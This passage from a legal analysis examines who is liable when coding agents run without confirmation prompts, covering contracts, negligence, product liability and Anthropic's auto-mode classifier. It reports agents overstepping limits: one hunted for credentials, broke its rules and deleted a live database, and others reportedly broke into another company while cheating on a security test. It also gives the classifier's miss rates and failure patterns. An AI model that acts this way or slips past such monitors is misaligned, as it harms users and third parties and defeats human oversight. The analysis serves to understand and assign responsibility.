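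If a court extended that rule from sport to software, a wrong guess by the model would probably count as an inherent risk of letting it work alone. A safety setting that fails without warning would not count as one, because the user was relying on it to reduce the danger.

### What the contracts add

The terms of service go further than any dialog, and they vary by plan. Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code users on Free, Pro and Max plans, while its commercial terms cover those on Team and Enterprise plans and programmers who pay through the API.

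Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the user is responsible for all "Actions", which include anything Claude does to software or data on the user's behalf, and acts "solely at [their] own risk". These clauses apply in every mode, so a user who reads each confirmation prompt carefully has accepted the same contractual responsibility as one who has turned the prompts off. Anthropic also tells users not to rely on Actions without independently confirming their accuracy, which is difficult advice to follow when each action runs immediately.

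Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, the standard contract for Cursor, a user who enables a feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation" is "assuming all risks", including data loss. The user is also solely responsible for having suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. The business agreement repeats the clause almost word for word.

The clause fits Run Everything almost exactly, but it fits a single allowlist entry much less well, because allowing one command is hardly "enabling" automatic execution in the ordinary sense. Such an entry is one possible explanation of the PocketOS accident.

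A business customer would have an extra argument if Plan Mode failed to hold back changes, because Anysphere warrants in its business agreement that Cursor will perform substantially as its documentation describes. The standard terms contain no such promise. Anthropic also supplies its services "as is", with almost no guarantee of quality, to both consumers and businesses.

The contracts also limit what the company pays if it is at fault, and require the customer to cover some claims that other people bring against the company, a promise called an indemnity. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the other three contracts compare as follows.

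| Contract | Most the company will pay the customer | Outside claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Any claim related to the customer's use of the service or to its Actions |
| Anthropic, commercial | Twelve months' fees, with nothing for lost data | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to prohibited uses |
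| Anysphere, standard | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Claims from misuse, from breaking the terms or the law, or over rights in the user's inputs |
| Anysphere, business | Twelve months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with nothing for lost data | Claims over rights in the customer's data, or from use that breaks the agreement |

Someone who pays Anthropic $20 a month could recover at most $120 under the consumer terms. For a company that spends $5,000 a month, the limit under the commercial terms is $60,000. But Anthropic excludes some losses, including lost data, profits and revenue, so the higher limit may be worth very little in the most likely kind of accident, the loss of data such as a database.

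Other companies use similar terms. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of twelve months' payments or $100, and required only businesses to indemnify it. Loyal Agents, a project that classifies AI companies' terms, records a cap of $200 or twelve months' fees for Google's consumer Gemini service. It also quotes OpenAI's business terms, under which OpenAI and its customer "are not legal partners or agents". Such clauses are routine, but this one helps OpenAI deny that it owes its customer the duties of loyalty and care that a human agent owes the person they act for.

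Platforms also protect themselves through their terms. The cloud host Vercel tells customers in its *Updates to legal terms* that the actions of their authorised users bind them. Vercel could argue that an agent is an authorised user if the customer gave it a key, but the argument would be weaker if the agent found the key itself, as at PocketOS. Cloudship, a much smaller vendor, requires customers in its *Terms of Service* to cover claims arising from the actions of their "infrastructure agents". Consumer services are starting to add similar terms. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes an Instacart clause that extends to access by "AI Agents you enable".

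A contract with one company in the chain doesn't necessarily protect the others. A Cursor user's contract is with Anysphere, even when an Anthropic model writes the command. In the business agreement, Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of its outside model suppliers, but the cap on damages covers only Anysphere and its corporate affiliates. The cap therefore wouldn't cover Anthropic, but it would cover SpaceXAI if Cursor used one of its models, because Cursor is now part of SpaceX and SpaceXAI is an affiliate.

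### Limits on what a user can sign away

Courts read these clauses strictly. Texas law governs Anysphere's business agreement, and Texas courts generally enforce a clause that protects a company from its own negligence only if that protection is stated specifically and conspicuously. The automatic-execution clause transfers "all risks" to the customer without mentioning Anysphere's negligence, so it may not cover an accident that Anysphere carelessly caused. Anysphere would still have a separate clause excluding liability for lost data, which does mention negligence.

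Many courts also refuse to enforce terms that waive a company's liability for gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. The California Supreme Court did so in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a disabled girl drowned at a city-run summer camp and the city relied on a waiver her mother had signed. California law governs Anthropic's commercial terms for customers outside Europe. A single model error is unlikely to count as gross negligence, but it might be gross negligence for a vendor to keep selling a safety mode for months when it knew the mode didn't work.

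Anysphere's business agreement lifts its liability cap for gross negligence, but not its exclusion of liability for lost data. A customer who proved gross negligence might therefore still recover nothing for lost data, unless a court refused to enforce the exclusion.

English law almost expressly rejects the last step of the consent argument. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a person who agrees to a clause excluding a trader's liability for negligence has not accepted the risk merely by agreeing. A British consumer's click on "accept" is therefore some evidence of consent, but it isn't conclusive. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 has the same rule for contracts between businesses, although Anthropic's choice of Irish law for British business customers may keep that Act from applying.

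European Union law also says that standard terms don't bind consumers if they create a significant imbalance against them. ConductAtlas suggests that broad indemnities in AI contracts could fail that test. Such indemnities are more likely to be enforceable in American contracts between businesses. Anthropic has separate consumer terms for the European Economic Area and for the United Kingdom, so it doesn't expect the American wording to work everywhere.

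The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and bars producers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A hobbyist who lost family photographs to a defective agent could claim compensation despite having accepted the agent's terms of service. A company such as PocketOS could not, because the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes.

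A self-employed programmer who does paid work on a Pro plan is under Anthropic's consumer terms, with the low cap and the broad indemnity. But the programmer may not have a consumer's legal protection, because British and European law generally define a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession.

### People who agreed to nothing

All of these clauses concern claims between a customer and a supplier. The software company in the earlier example can't waive the claims of its clinics or of the patient whose appointment disappeared, because a contract generally binds only the people who made it. If the patient sues the harness developer, the warning dialog is not a defence in itself, but the user's decision to turn off the prompts may affect how a court divides the blame.

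The indemnity matters after the patient has won. Suppose a court orders the harness developer to pay the patient $300,000, and the developer has spent $100,000 on lawyers. Under an indemnity as broad as the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, the developer could then demand $400,000 from the user. The patient keeps the award whether or not the user pays. A user on a $20 plan could have claimed at most $120 from the developer for their own losses, but the indemnity has no cap. In practice, the developer can recover only what the user has, so if the user has only $50,000, the developer must cover the other $350,000 itself.

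Anthropic's commercial indemnity is narrower but might still apply here. It covers claims related to the customer's inputs, and Anthropic could argue that the instruction to delete leftover databases was an input. The cap on liability doesn't apply to indemnities. The exceptions to the indemnity include fraud, wilful misconduct and breaches of the agreement, but not Anthropic's ordinary negligence. The customer could reasonably reply that California courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's active negligence unless the contract clearly requires it.

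Anysphere's terms forbid customers from sending it information regulated by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. If the agent had opened "bookings-2" to see what was in it, that check would probably have saved the database, but it could also have sent patients' details to Anysphere in breach of the agreement. Under the business version, the software company would then have to cover third-party claims related to that use, and its liability to Anysphere would no longer be capped.

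### "Users can check for themselves"

Google raised a related defence in a German case in 2026, arguing that readers could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a regional court in Munich granted the publisher an interim injunction on May 28 and held Google directly liable for the false statements.

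The judges rejected this. They treated the summaries as Google's own statements, over which Google "alone has influence" (The Next Web, *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*). They also found that readers had no indication that the content might be unreliable (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google disagreed with the description of its product, telling The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

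The part of this reasoning about third parties also applies to AI agents. The publisher took no part in the exchange between Google and its readers, much as the clinics take no part in the exchange between a programmer and an agent. Google could not answer the publisher's complaint by saying that somebody else might have caught the mistake. Likewise, a harness developer shouldn't be able to dismiss the clinics' claim merely because its user could have kept the prompts on.

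The analogy is weak in other respects. The case was about false statements, and the court ordered Google to stop making them rather than awarding compensation for lost data. Google's readers hadn't asked for a riskier kind of summary, and the court found no warning that the summaries were unreliable, whereas a bypass user has usually turned on a setting and often seen a warning. No harness developer "alone has influence" over a deletion when the user supplies the task, the access key and the permission setting. An interim ruling by one regional court also has limited authority, even in Germany.

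In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier draws a broader principle from the ruling, arguing that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it holds a company responsible for its human writers and representatives. He cites Air Canada, which told a tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and sided with the passenger to whom the chatbot had promised a discount.

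Schneier's argument is aimed at large companies that deploy AI to the public, but the organisation that deploys a coding agent is usually its user. His principle would make PocketOS answerable to the car-rental businesses for what its agent did, regardless of what it could later recover from Cursor or Railway.

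## The user's duty of care towards other people

A waiver between a user and a vendor does not reduce what the user owes to anyone else. Whether the user must compensate someone else depends on who that person is and what they lost.

Customers can usually start with their contract. They would not have to prove carelessness if it required the clinics' records to be kept safe, but they would if it required only reasonable care.

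People with no contract to rely on usually have to prove negligence. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI defences, sets out the state's broad starting rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care. The patient whose treatment came too late has the strongest negligence claim, because the injury is physical and anyone who sells appointment software to clinics knows that patients depend on it.

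Businesses that lose only money have more trouble recovering damages. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a builder whose delays had cost it customers, although the builder's contract was with the county. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. A business whose own records the agent was handling resembles the restaurant, while a pharmacy that lost trade because the clinic next door had to close resembles the businesses near the leak.

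### Whether turning off the prompts is careless

Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

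These invented figures show how the test works. Suppose a session in bypass mode, with a key to a live system, has a one in 5,000 chance of destroying $100,000 worth of other people's data. The expected loss is $20 a session. A container that cuts the agent off from the live system takes ten minutes to set up, which costs $15 if the developer's time is worth $90 an hour. The container costs less than the expected loss it prevents, so working without it is careless.

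This result is narrow and would reverse for a developer who costs more than $120 an hour. But developers don't have to rebuild the container for every session, and other precautions are even cheaper. In the table, each precaution is considered on its own, with no others in place.

| Precaution (illustrative figures) | Cost per session | Expected loss avoided per session | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
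| Container with no route to the live system, built each time | $15 | $20 | Yes, narrowly |
| The same container, reused for 100 sessions | $0.15 | $20 | Yes |
| A key that can't delete live data, set up once for 100 sessions | $0.15 | $18, if it stops nine accidents in ten | Yes |
| A backup that cuts the loss to $5,000 | $1 | $19 | Yes |
| Reading 40 prompts for 15 seconds each | $15 | $6.67, if the user would stop one accident in three | No |
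| Reading the same prompts more attentively | $15 | $18, if the user would stop nine in ten | Yes |

On these figures, a user who turns off the prompts and puts nothing in their place is careless. Turning them off is not careless in itself, unless the user would have read them well. Once a backup is in place, the remaining expected loss is $1 a session, which doesn't justify spending $15 on another precaution. A developer in bypass mode who has a tested backup and gives the agent a key with limited access may therefore be taking more care than one who approves prompts all day while the agent holds a key with full access.

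The loss in Hand's test includes other people's losses, which a developer focused on their own project can easily underestimate. If one accident in a hundred also delayed a patient's treatment and caused a $5 million injury, the expected loss would rise from $20 to $30 a session. For a hobby website with $500 worth of data, the expected loss would be ten cents a session, and few precautions would be worth the trouble.

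Small risks also add up. A developer who runs five such sessions a day for 250 days has about a 22% chance of at least one accident. Most people who work this way for a year will have no accidents, so a clean record is poor evidence that they were careful.

Courts seldom do this arithmetic, partly because nobody knows the true probability. They also look at what the manufacturer recommends and what other people in the trade do. Ignoring Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode only in a container without internet access would count against a developer, but it wouldn't settle the matter. The developer might answer that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Hand dealt with a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug companies didn't supply radios either, but Hand found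 the owners at fault because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Whether a prompt would have prevented the harm

A careless user doesn't have to pay for a loss that would have happened anyway. Such a user can use the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts to argue that the loss would have happened even with prompts on, since someone who approves every command gets the same result as someone in bypass mode. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

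But an overall approval rate can't show that a user would have approved a dangerous command. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, it could be among the 30 that users refuse or the 970 that they approve.

Some evidence suggests that people do stop dangerous commands when asked to confirm them. To test auto mode, which replaces the prompts with a classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go further than its user wanted. In some cases an employee had refused the action, and reviewers flagged others afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many were refused, and its employees may be more attentive than most users. The classifier missed 17% of the 52, or about nine. Anthropic calls that a substantial improvement on bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, so it still sees some value in an attentive person reading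 the prompts.

A claimant generally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss. If the user would have stopped only one dangerous command in three when prompted, a claim based on the missing prompt seems to fail. But a defendant can't escape liability by proving that they would have been careless in a different way. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy who was struggling to breathe, and said she wouldn't have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come. The House of Lords held that this would not help the hospital if leaving out the tube would have been negligent. The family lost only because a responsible body of doctors would also have decided against the tube.

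By the same reasoning, a developer can't defend turning off the prompts by saying "I never read them". The court would ask whether a reasonably careful person who read this prompt might still have approved the command. Approval is unlikely if the command plainly deletes "bookings-2", and more likely if the deletion is buried in a long script.

Courts must decide how much attention they can reasonably expect from users, a problem that medicine has had for years. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, cites research on hospital software that warns doctors of dangerous drug combinations so often that they ignore the warnings or turn them off. The software keeps a record that they did so. Selbst sees two possible responses. Courts could demand unusual attentiveness, which would lead fewer people to use the technology, or accept what an average person can manage, which would leave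 more injured people without compensation.

The stricter approach would be hard on users who leave the prompts on. Negligence law already makes people pay for momentary lapses, so a developer who reads 300 prompts properly and misreads the next could still be liable. A claimant would often do better to base the claim on the missing backup, or on a key that gave the agent more access than it needed. Keeping backups and limiting access don't depend on anyone's attention, so it is much easier to prove that they would have prevented the loss.

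### Errors the user could not predict

Selbst's main argument is about errors that users can't predict. He was writing about AI that advises a person, such as a program that recommends a treatment. People use these tools because they find patterns that humans miss, so a doctor often can't tell an unusually good recommendation from a wrong one. Selbst accepts that the harm is foreseeable in the usual legal sense, because everyone knows the tool will sometimes be wrong and patients will suffer. But knowing this doesn't help the doctor decide what to do about a particular patient. If it was reasonable to use the tool at all, a court can hold the doctor liable for all its errors or for none. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to hold doctors liable for all of them, so injured people would regularly lose their cases.

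This argument only partly fits coding agents, because nobody needs superhuman insight to see that deleting a live database is a mistake. Selbst discusses an experimental drone that was supposed to fly to the centre of a circle but learned to leave the circle, because its trainers would then carry it back to the middle. He says that if the software had been instructing a person with a joystick, that person would have recognised the instruction as nonsense and been at fault for following it. A user who selects bypass mode has removed the person who would have checked the instruction, and can't then complain that there was no opportunity to notice the mistake. The user also decided beforehand which systems the agent could reach, and didn't need to predict any particular error to do that sensibly.

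Selbst's concern is more persuasive when an agent does something quite unlike its task. In 2020 he expected the category of harm to become hard to foresee only if AI became more general and autonomous, which it now has. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer who asks an agent to tidy up some databases would hardly expect it to attack another company. But Selbst also noted that, paradoxically, more of what a system does becomes foreseeable once people know it could do almost anything.

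Other scholars, such as Abungu (2026) in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argue that courts should deal with this by looking at the category of harm rather than the exact chain of events. In one of Abungu's examples, which is close to the clinic case, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. He argues that developers shouldn't be able to use AI's unpredictability as a defence, because it results largely from their choosing performance over systems they could interpret and control.

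Abungu's proposal concerns developers and personal injury, and most users had no part in designing the model. But a user who turns off the prompts makes a smaller choice of the same kind as the developer's, giving up some control to save time. Abungu reports that another scholar, Maarten Herbosch, would apply the category approach to users as well as developers.

Some of these categories are hard to call unforeseeable, because Anthropic has published examples of them. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other keys, much as the agent at PocketOS later did. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

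Some accidents will happen even when the user takes reasonable care, and under negligence alone the victim then gets nothing from the user. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

### Tool, employee or dangerous animal

Courts often deal with a new technology by comparing it with something familiar. They could treat an agent as a tool, an employee or a dangerous animal, and their choice could determine whether a careful user has to pay damages.

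If the law treats the agent as a tool, the user is liable only for using it carelessly. This approach is the closest to current law, and it focuses on people who can change their behaviour. Selbst worries that if liability moved entirely to manufacturers, professionals could escape their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer".

The comparison works less well when the agent chooses its own means. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that an agent is an actor and not a mere tool, because the user delegates authority to it, while its developer also shapes what it does. Krook is writing about criminal law, but his point matters for compensation too. Unlike a saw, an agent can find credentials its user never mentioned and use them to enter someone else's system. If it does so despite a careful user's precautions, the victim has to prove a case against one of the companies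 behind the agent or bear the loss.

Treating the agent as an employee would help that victim. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the employee carefully. The user of an agent is in a similar position because they set the goal, leave much of the method to the agent and keep the benefit.

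Written safety rules wouldn't protect the user either. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One did so anyway, and the company was liable because he was still doing its work, however badly. By analogy, PocketOS could not defend itself against a claim by pointing to the rules it had written for its agent. The permission setting would also matter much less, because employers are liable for their employees' mistakes whether or not they were supervising them.

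Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the same act would have been negligent if a person had done it. Deciding who the employer is would be harder. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to another company, and the driver carelessly injured someone. The House of Lords held the harbour authority responsible, because the company hiring the crane could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the controls. A user likewise tells an agent what to do, but the model provider trained it in how to do it. The employee comparison could therefore lead a court to hold the model provider responsible instead of the user.

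The third comparison, with keeping animals, would be the hardest on users. Under the traditional common-law rule, people who keep wild animals are liable for the harm the animals do, however careful the keepers were. People who keep domestic animals are liable in the same way if they knew the animal was dangerous. Farrar describes a "canine agentic framework" that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain are developing at Harvard, which classifies AI systems by their risk and by whether someone can be held accountable for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner, such as a city's advice chatbot, is a Pomeranian, and a high-risk one with an owner is a pit bull. Systems without an accountable owner are foxes if the risk is low and wolves if it is high. Under this scheme, a coding agent confined to a test project would be a Pomeranian, and the same agent with a key to the clinics'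 live records would be closer to a pit bull.

The old rule's requirement of knowledge suits bypass mode well, because a user who typed a flag containing "dangerously" can hardly deny being warned. The victim wouldn't have to work out which precaution would have prevented the accident. Users would still have a reason to be careful, because having fewer accidents would mean paying less in damages.

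On the other hand, an agent can be less predictable to its user than a dog is to its owner, because the model provider can change its behaviour for every user overnight. An agent's danger depends mostly on what it can access, so a rule that treated every agent in bypass mode like a pit bull would cover a lot of harmless work. Strict liability could also bankrupt a hobbyist with no insurance, and if users always paid for the harm, makers would have less reason to improve their products.

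The employee comparison seems fairest for a business that uses an agent on other people's records. The business profits from the work, can buy insurance, and would have to pay if a human employee made the same mistake. The tool comparison is fairer to a hobbyist, who has no such profits to offset the risk.

### When an employee turned off the prompts

If an employee carelessly turned off the prompts, the employer would usually be vicariously liable because a person did something wrong at work, and a court wouldn't need any of these comparisons. A company policy against bypass mode would be no more of a defence than the bus company's instructions were. The result would probably be different if the developer was using the agent on a private project, or was an independent contractor, because companies generally aren't vicariously liable for contractors.

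The employer may also have been negligent itself, for example by giving a junior developer the live key, never testing its backups, or leaving bypass mode available when a managed setting could have disabled it. A claim for that negligence can succeed even if the developer behaved reasonably with the tools and instructions the company provided.

In principle, the victim can sue the developer as well, but the employer usually has more money. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs, which makes it difficult for the employer to recover the money from the developer. English law is harsher on employees in theory. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer's insurers, suing in its name, to recover from a lorry driver who had carelessly run over his father at work. Insurers rarely use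 this right against ordinary employees.

### Blaming the agent

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, users can't argue in their defense that the agent acted on its own and so no person is to blame. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that the law bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

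The ban still lets a defendant bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". If the patient sued the software company in California, the company couldn't argue that the agent deleted the database by itself, but it could argue that a prompt would have made no difference, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that the cloud host should have delayed the deletion. It could also blame the model provider, but presumably not the model, which is neither a person nor a legal entity.

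The foreseeability defence is close to the banned argument that "the agent did it by itself", and the same evidence may support both. The defence that nobody could have predicted the agent's action is acceptable because it concerns what the defendant could have known. Judges will have to distinguish between the two.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and noted that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case. Business groups feared that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about the AI. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it affects, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts thinks the Act makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway. Another firm, LCW, tells employers in its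 summary, *AB 316* (2025), that the user of the AI, not the technology, may be liable. That is true, but the Act applies equally to developers and doesn't make anyone liable by itself.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports his argument that when someone tells a tool to do something and it obeys, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he also said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

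Ferguson was mainly criticising AI companies, but his reasoning also applies to a user who gave the instruction. His reasoning is less useful when the agent did something nobody had told it to do. Brinsa points out that the agent at PocketOS broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had been given. Records of that access would help show who was careless. Ferguson's remarks are not law, and the FTC doesn't decide private claims between a user and the people the agent harmed.

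The White House also wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, though experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Hacking law may be one gap. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If an agent in bypass mode broke into a stranger's server while doing an innocent task, its user probably wouldn't have intended that. The stranger would then have to sue for negligence instead, and prove that the user should have controlled the agent better.

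## Whether an agent that can run without confirmation is defectively designed

A person harmed by an agent may also sue the company that made the harness. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, and the injured person doesn't have to identify a careless employee. Bypass mode works as its maker intended in every copy, so the injured person would have to argue that the design itself is unreasonably unsafe.

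### Whether software is a product

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption, and includes other things that people distribute and use in much the same way. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that this framework does not fit a partly autonomous system that creates risks of its own.

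Courts have reached different answers on whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a program that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims over the chatbot app her son had used before he killed himself, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its messages. A coding agent resembles the app more than the court program, because companies sell it to the public and a complaint about its permission settings is about what the software does.

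In Europe, legislation has settled whether software counts as a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product, whether or not the maker charges for it. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text its legislators adopted, confirm that the directive covers AI systems and cloud software. The directive excludes free and open-source agents that their developers supply non-commercially, but a company that builds one into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

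The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but the EU corrected it in May. A harness released in autumn 2026 would probably start outside the new rules. A later update would bring the harness under them if the update increased or altered the danger and changed the product in a way the maker had not foreseen in its original risk assessment. A bug fix wouldn't qualify, but replacing human approval with a classifier might.

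EU countries also have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* by Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian app developer. Until a country acts, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. They have to rely on older rules, under which software is less clearly a product.

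Januschewsky, who builds his software with Claude Code, warns small firms that anyone who sells an app will count as a manufacturer. The company in the clinic example would count as one too. If its appointment service failed because an agent had deleted the database, the patient could argue that the service was defective and claim compensation from the company without proving that turning off the prompts was careless.

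### Expectations and warnings

Many American courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Someone who selected bypass mode would find this consumer expectations test hard to rely on, because they expected the agent not to ask for confirmation. But the test could still help someone like the Antigravity user, who expected to lose only temporary files.

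In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but they are unlikely to know how often a well-designed agent deletes the wrong database. A court would therefore probably want expert evidence about the agent's design.

The EU directive has a similar standard, "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", but it is based on the expectations of the public at large rather than those of the particular user. This helps the patient, because the public can expect software not to erase medical appointments even if one programmer was willing to take the risk.

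A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. Anthropic has a good defence against a user who typed the flag, because its name contains "dangerously" and Anthropic has publicly called it "unsafe in most situations". The user would have to argue that the warning was too vague, for example because it didn't mention that agents sometimes search for credentials they weren't given. They would also have to show that a better warning would have changed their behaviour, which is difficult for someone who clicks through dialogs without reading them. Some states make this easier by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning.

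Even a good warning doesn't necessarily excuse a bad design. Mukherjee and Chang point out that, under the Restatement, a warning doesn't substitute for safety that the maker could reasonably have built in. Under the EU recitals, a maker similarly can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

### Safer ways to build the product

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts weigh the danger the alternative would remove against what the alternative would cost and how much less useful it would make the product.

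Other companies' designs can show that an alternative is practical. Mukherjee and Chang discuss a Cruise robotaxi that dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, because its software misread the collision and tried to pull over. Waymo and Mobileye have published designs in which a car stops after a collision, which suggests that Cruise's car could have done the same.

A harness developer could make sandboxing compulsory. Anthropic advises users to run bypass mode in containers, and it could prevent the mode from starting anywhere else, but users could then no longer choose it for work on a cloud account. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability.

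Requiring confirmation only for irreversible actions, with no setting to turn it off, would interfere much less with ordinary work. Claude Code's remaining prompt for critical folders shows that this is feasible, though a claimant would emphasize that a variable can remove that prompt. The main drawback is that overnight jobs would have to stop if nobody was there to answer.

Such a check would have to recognise destructive commands, but a script with a harmless name may delete a table. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that first runs each command in a sandbox and shows the approver its effects, which adds about half a second per allowed command. But a sandbox can't safely test a request to a live cloud host, the kind of command that deleted PocketOS's data.

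Auto mode is the most direct alternative, because Anthropic built it to replace the bypass flag. It helps a claimant less if the accident happened before its release, since courts usually consider what was feasible when the maker sold the product. Under the EU directive, a better product doesn't by itself make another one defective.

But Anthropic now offers both modes, so it would have to explain why bypass mode is still needed. It could reasonably reply that a classifier protects very little in an empty container, while adding cost and sometimes blocking harmless work. It could also say that users would find other ways to avoid the checks.

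New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A reversing school bus had injured a worker, and the bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm. The court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for leaving the alarm optional if three conditions were met:

- The buyer knew the product well and knew that the safety feature was available.
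- The product was not unreasonably dangerous without the feature in some normal uses.
- The buyer was in a position to weigh the risks and benefits for its own use.

A software company that allows bypass mode only in containers meets all three conditions, but a hobbyist who copied the bypass flag from a web page probably doesn't.

### How much safer auto mode is

Anthropic published its first error rates when it released auto mode in March 2026, and Anthropic added more in August.

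| Test | Sample | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11%; the testers missed 86% |

A claimant would probably quote the 17% of dangerous attempts that get through, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". That figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also adjusted part of the classifier using the same 52 cases, which may make the result look better than it would on new ones. The 17% can't be read as an accident rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how often agents make dangerous attempts.

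In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

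A claimant could use Anthropic's own figures to dispute that judgment. The classifier has a fast first stage that flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage that clears most false alarms. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones.

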